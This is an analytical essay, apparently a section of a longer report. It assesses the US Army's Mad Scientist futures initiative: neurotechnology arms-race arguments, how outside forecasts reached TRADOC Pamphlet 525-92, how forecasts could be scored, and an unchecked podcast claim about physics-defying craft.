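The case for uniting government, industry and universities is stronger than the case for bolder projects. In a 2026 lecture summarised in Small Wars Journal's *The emerging armamentarium of cognitive warfare with Dr. James Giordano* (2026), Giordano said that rivals often used a "triple helix" of government, research and commerce. He said operational readiness could take as little as 120 to 160 days. That may be possible for software or a small device, but NEO took more than two years to go from its first patient to approval.

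The commission recommends a grand research challenge and a national coordination office, but many of its other proposals are administrative. For example, it identified a gap of about a year between a device's approval and national Medicare coverage, and it wants BCIs included in a new programme that could cut that gap to two months.

### The risk of an arms race

Warnings of this kind can help create the race they describe. Giordano and DiEuliis argued that competing national programmes had laid the basis for a neuroscience "race", and recommended a "toolkit" to sustain American "hegemony in global influence operations". A Chinese official who read that recommendation would have good reason to request a larger budget. American interest was not new. In *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, Tennison and Moreno (2012) described a decade in which the US security establishment had come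 to see neuroscience as integral to its needs.

Each side also has to guess the other's intentions, because the same research can have medical or military uses. Giordano and DiEuliis acknowledged that many DARPA brain projects aimed at medical treatment. Their list of Chinese research themes is also largely medical, including trauma, tumours, pain and addiction, yet they presented it as evidence of military competition. They may be right about China's intentions, but the list doesn't show that those intentions are military.

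Appealing to a rival's lower standards can also weaken ethical limits at home, because if the United States relaxes a rule whenever a rival seems to lack it, the least scrupulous country sets the standard for everyone. Soldiers would be especially exposed, since they may find it hard to refuse an enhancement that a commander wants. Neuroethicists already worry that military access to neural data will outpace the safeguards, according to *AI-Powered Military Neurotech*, a notice from INSS, the National Defense University institute where Giordano now directs a centre.

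Giordano would reply that restraint by one country does not stop the others, and that a country has to understand these tools to defend against them. Kosal and Putney add that a country that adopts them late may have less say over international rules for their use. Giordano does not propose abandoning ethics. His method for assessing risk, set out in the 2026 lecture, covers whether a technology is available, who has access and a motive to use it, the algorithms involved, the consequences, and whether anyone can withdraw it afterwards. The last question matters particularly for an implant in a soldier who will one day leave the service. On an Information Professionals Association podcast in 2025, he also suggested that researchers study how neurotechnology, big data and AI might help nations avoid war.

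This reply justifies defensive research, such as ways to detect manipulation or protect neural data. It is a much weaker justification for offensive influence tools, which give a rival the same reason to build its own. Treaties could narrow the problem. Giordano and DiEuliis were right that the conventions on biological and chemical weapons don't cover devices and data, but they overstated the gap for new substances, because both conventions cover any agent, old or new, meant for hostile use.

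The policy argument would also be easier to defend without its opening claim about ethics. The United States could restore research funding, coordinate its agencies and pay for approved implants without permitting any experiment it now forbids.

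## How the Army used outside forecasts

### Describing the future instead of predicting it

In August 2016 General David Perkins, then commander of TRADOC, told a Mad Scientist conference at Georgetown University that people were too preoccupied with predicting the future. He asked the audience to describe it instead, by which he meant understanding which variables were changing without "hardwiring" a solution (Sheftick, 2016, *'Mad scientists' consider the security environment of 2050*).

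Perkins gave armour as one example. He had served in tanks and was used to having "tons and tons" of metal protect him. But anti-tank missiles were spreading, and an enemy could improve a missile's explosive charge far more cheaply than the Army could replace its vehicles. Perkins concluded that the Army needed another way to protect its soldiers.

A prediction on this subject would need an event, a date and a probability. For instance, a forecaster might give a 70 per cent chance that by 2030 a missile light enough for one soldier to carry will penetrate the front of the Army's main tank. The forecast could be wrong, and even a correct one could do harm if planners prepared only for that missile.

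A description would cover the costs of attacking and protecting a vehicle, who can buy the missiles, how quickly each side adapts, and what the Army would do if any of these changed. It fails if it omits a variable that turns out to matter, or if it includes so many possibilities that it rules nothing out. For example, a 2016 description that covered missiles but not cheap drones would have missed much of what later destroyed tanks in Ukraine.

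Perkins's distinction between describing the future and predicting it is useful, but the Army still has to predict. A tank may serve for thirty years, so if forecasters only describe the future, the official who approves the purchase has to rely on their own prediction of those years.

### From a talk to an official publication

An outside idea usually entered the programme through a conference talk or a contest entry. The team then summarised it on the blog, sometimes collected it with others in a longer information paper, and briefed senior leaders on it. TRADOC's analysts could also use it in an official publication. *Army Mad Scientist continues in its goal* (Melling, 2024) described a similar plan for 2025, in which a writing contest would gather ideas about how the Army might have to fight in 2034 and the results would feed into a conference in autumn 2025.

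The contests selected for originality. In December 2025 the initiative asked how the Army could gain a lasting advantage when each new weapon now gives one side a few weeks' lead at best. It received 29 entries, including haikus, comics and a strategic decision game. According to Small Wars Journal's *First Runners-up for the Mad Scientist CALLING ALL CREATORS Multi-Media Contest* (2026), the judges used six questions, including whether an entry made a compelling case for its topic's importance, whether it was "edgy", and whether it was worth publishing on the blog. None was about evidence or likelihood. Those criteria are fine for a contest meant to attract ideas, but somebody still has to check a winning idea before a planner relies on it.

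The Mad Scientist initiative collected ideas about AI through a crowdsourcing exercise on its blog. The exercise began on 10 October, probably in 2018, since the blog had opened in November 2017. About 115 people took part, from military units, government agencies, technology companies and universities. The initiative wanted to look beyond weapons that choose their own targets. Its broadest point was that AI had many other uses, which could speed war up to machine pace and disrupt routines built around people.

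The team divided the results into two parts. One contained takeaways that applied to the whole battlefield. The other sorted the best ideas under three headings that matched upcoming Army wargames:

- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- logistics
- command and control

Suppose a mechanic had suggested using AI to predict which trucks were about to break down. The team would file this under logistics. The designers of a wargame might then let one side keep 90 of its 100 trucks running instead of 75, which means 20 per cent more deliveries, and the players would find out whether the extra supplies changed the battle. The game would show how much the software might help if it worked. But because the designers made up the figure of 90, the Army would have to try the software on real trucks to find out whether it does work.

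The initiative said it intended the results for wargames, horizon scanning and planning the development of AI systems. No known public record traces any submission to a wargame result or a purchase.

### Pamphlet 525-92

The Army's process for using outside forecasts ends with an official publication, TRADOC Pamphlet 525-92, which is its general description of the operational environment. TRADOC released a new edition on 1 August 2024, which Melling and Pettigrew (2024), in *New operational environment study focuses on large-scale combat operations*, called a complete update of the 2019 one. The new edition has a narrower subject, large wars against well-armed states, and covers only ten years. The 2019 edition looked ahead to 2050, according to Inside Defense's *TRADOC pamphlet on 'the operational environment and the changing character of warfare'* (2019).

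TRADOC's *Operational Environment 2024-2034* (2024) identifies 12 conditions likely to shape a large war and five implications for the Army. The conditions include the spread of uncrewed systems, the difficulty of hiding on the battlefield, attacks on supply lines and on the United States, fighting in cities, and chemical weapons. The report gives figures for many of them. For example, a large war can use up the ammunition stocks of a corps or division in 72 to 96 hours. Russia was firing 20,000 artillery rounds a day in late 2022, and the rate fell to 5,000 as Ukraine struck its depots and supply routes. Planners can use figures like these, unlike the headings in Canton's slide deck.

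The pamphlet does not mention Canton or the Mad Scientist initiative. TRADOC said it came from its own analysts' study of hostile states and recent wars, and from work with other intelligence organisations. TRADOC especially thanked the National Ground Intelligence Center and the intelligence directorate of Army Futures Command.

The analysts' work does share themes with Canton's. They wrote that cyber weapons combined with forces in the other domains could have "an effect greater than the sum of its parts". They called this combination "convergence", a word Canton used in a very similar sense. They also expected war to become deadlier as sensors, automation and precise weapons came together. But "convergence" is also a standard term in Army doctrine for combining capabilities from several domains, and the analysts took most of their examples from Ukraine and the 2020 war between Armenia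 and Azerbaijan, so they could easily have written both passages without hearing him speak.

One of the pamphlet's four stated assumptions is that revolutionary technological changes affecting large-scale combat are unlikely before 2034. This is hard to reconcile with Canton's main claim, "exponential convergence". If his talks influenced the writers at all, they didn't persuade them of that claim.

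In the known citations, the podcast cites the pamphlet rather than the other way around. Army Mad Scientist quoted the pamphlet in the notes for two episodes in August 2025, and the notes for Canton's last episode recommend it to listeners. TRADOC's *How China Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations* and *How Russia Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations* also build on it. An idea in the pamphlet could therefore spread widely within the Army.

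Canton is more likely to have influenced the 2019 edition. TRADOC's *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Warfare* (2019) came out less than six months after his Austin keynote and, like his slide deck, looks ahead to 2050. It is not known whether the paper drew on his ideas. The Army documents known to mention him are agendas, a speaker booklet, announcements and podcast pages. They show that the Army invited him and thought well of him, but not that a planner used anything he said.

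### What the Army got from it

The Army has described the programme's value in broad terms. U.S. Army (2016) credited three Mad Scientist events with informing investments in science and technology. U.S. Army (2018) made almost the same claim for the 2017 conferences and two crowdsourcing exercises, and added that they had informed modernisation priorities. "Informed" could mean that a talk redirected a budget or only that someone on the budget staff watched it. Determining which would require knowing what the Army bought and what it would have bought otherwise.

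Matt Santaspirt of Army Futures Command made more modest claims in *Mad Scientist initiative helps illustrate 'realm of the possible'* (Suits, 2019). He said that the Army "always talks to itself" and that the programme was a way out of the echo chamber. It offered a range of possibilities, and the goal was "to be less wrong than our adversary". This goal is sensible, since an army needs only to be better prepared than the one it fights, but progress towards it is almost impossible to check because the adversary's forecasts are secret. Santaspirt gave no example of a decision that the team's findings had changed.

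APAN, the Defense Department's site for sharing unclassified work with outsiders, recorded 1,924 downloads of an anthology of the blog and between 143 and 370 for several individual papers. Those are respectable numbers for specialist writing, but downloads don't show that anyone read the work or acted on it.

Outside criticism of the programme has been sparse and mild. Defense News found that the 2016 conference had left some participants enlightened and others confused, and attributed this partly to the "necessary nebulousness" of looking more than thirty years ahead. A stronger criticism, which applies to military futures work in general, is that forecasters often make vague claims with no date or probability, and nobody later checks who was right.

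The 2024 pamphlet is a fair test of this, since it is more careful than most of the material that outsiders supplied.

| Claim in the pamphlet | Date | What a scorer would need |
|---|---|---|
| China will probably have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads | 2033 | An agreed estimate of the arsenal |
| China is likely to match or surpass US space capabilities | 2034 | A definition of "parity" |
| Even fewer people will be available and eligible for the Army to recruit | 2034 | A figure for 2024 |
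| Large wars will be increasingly lethal | None | A date and a measure, such as deaths per thousand soldiers |

Only the claim about warheads is nearly ready to score. The words "probably" and "likely" give some idea of the odds. A US intelligence standard defines both as a chance of roughly 55 to 80 per cent, but TRADOC didn't include a scale, so readers have to guess whether its analysts followed that standard.

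A forecast is easy to score once it has a date and a probability. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If an analyst makes ten such forecasts and seven come true, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering "50 per cent" every time. If only five come true, the average is 0.29, which is worse. After a few years of scoring forecasts this way, the Army would know which outside experts to invite back.

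Defenders of futures work reply that it should be judged by whether it prevents surprise, not by its accuracy. Alexander Kott's talk in April 2026 was about preparing for "black swan" technologies, according to Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026). A black swan is a rare event with large effects that few people expected. Nobody can give a reliable probability for one, but an officer who has already imagined it may recognise it sooner and recover faster. Imagining it can also guide choices. If the Army can't tell whether missiles will defeat armour, it can buy some protection that works either way, such as decoys or vehicles that spread out.

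This reply seems right for rare events. It is much weaker for ordinary questions, such as how many drones an enemy will have in five years, where forecasters can give dates and probabilities. It also makes success too easy to claim. Santaspirt suggested that people might see what the team had discovered "as it comes to light down the road". With hundreds of blog posts to search, somebody will find one that resembles almost any later event. For a better test, the Army could list the developments that surprised it, check whether the programme had raised each one beforehand, and ask whether anyone had prepared as a result.

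Pamphlet 525-92's assumption that revolutionary technology is unlikely is also awkward for defenders of outside forecasts. If such forecasts are meant to protect the Army from technological surprise, they ought to have made a difference here, but the analysts set the possibility aside in one line. The analysts could answer that a ten-year guide for training has to assume something, and that they wrote "unlikely", not "impossible". Even so, adding a page on what would change if the assumption failed would have taken little effort.

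### Craft that "defy physics"

Canton's last known appearance was the January 2025 podcast with Giordano on unidentified anomalous phenomena, and it is a good test of how carefully the team checked what it published. Small Wars Journal's *Mad Scientists Initiative* describes the programme as bringing outside ideas into the Army through a "credible, fair, and transparent process". The episode notes open with the unattributed claim about craft that "defy physics" and move at least a hundred times faster than anything people can build.

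Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts. The SR-71, the fastest crewed jet, flew at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An object going a hundred times faster would travel roughly 97 kilometres a second and cross the continental United States in under a minute. Meteors glow brightly when they enter the atmosphere at up to about 72 kilometres a second, so an object moving even faster through the lower atmosphere should be very easy to notice.

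The only support in the notes from The Convergence is the intelligence director's assessment of sightings from 2004 to 2021, which found that most of the objects were probably physical, a category that includes ordinary objects such as weather balloons.

By then a later and much broader review was available. The All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office, the Pentagon's office for these sightings, had gone through every official US investigation since 1945, searched classified and unclassified archives and conducted about 30 interviews. Its *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) states that no investigation had confirmed any sighting as extraterrestrial technology, and that most sightings were misidentified ordinary objects. Many cases remained unsolved, but the office expected that better data would explain most of those too. It finished the review in February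 2024, eleven months before the podcast, but the notes don't mention it.

The Pentagon's investigation of itself is a reason to want outside scrutiny, but it isn't evidence for the craft.

The guests recommended an expert appointment, more openness and a standing committee. These recommendations are sounder than the opening claim because none of them depends on it. The committee was also meant to help investigators in the field, for example with security clearances. The Pentagon's review found that earlier investigations had suffered from irregular staffing and poor data, which gives some support for the committee. The editors could have led with that finding, but they chose the most startling sentence. The mistake about SyNAPSE in the 2023 notes suggests that this wasn't the only time they published a guest's claim without checking it.

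The notes end with the usual disclaimer, which is fair because the Army shouldn't have to endorse every guest. But the disclaimer doesn't help a soldier who found the claim on an Army podcast, attributed to a "proclaimed Mad Scientist", and wants to know whether it is true.

### The initiative after TRADOC

The initiative continued after October 2025, when TRADOC merged into the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM). It stayed with the intelligence staff, now the T2COM G-2, whose members judged the contest that opened two months later. The blog moved to a T2COM web address. The address and the judges suggest that T2COM runs the blog, although Small Wars Journal has called it the Army War College's.

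The programme seems to have slowed. The blog published about six posts a month from its launch in 2017 to its 500th post in August 2024, and fewer than four a month from then to its 595th in October 2026. The podcast released only two episodes between October 2025 and April 2026, one on a logistics wargame and one on China's view of hybrid warfare.

The initiative's mix of contributors has hardly changed. In September 2026, Chauhan's *Sabotage as a Service* presented a staff analyst's study of Russian sabotage in Europe. Chauhan's *Non-Kinetic Warfare and a Way Ahead*, from the same month, introduced an article by Stefan Banach, a retired colonel and another "proclaimed Mad Scientist", who proposed an international convention on non-kinetic war.

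Giordano was still writing for the blog that October. In a post published in *The Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026), he and Elise Annett argued that AI is shrinking the time between detecting a target and acting on it until people can barely intervene. They called this "cognitive compression" and proposed a new framework in which commanders would direct people and machines together while remaining morally accountable. Their evidence included systems in Ukraine that find and attack targets with less and less human oversight. They thought the change might transform the US Army. Two years earlier, the same intelligence staff had assumed that such revolutionary change was unlikely.
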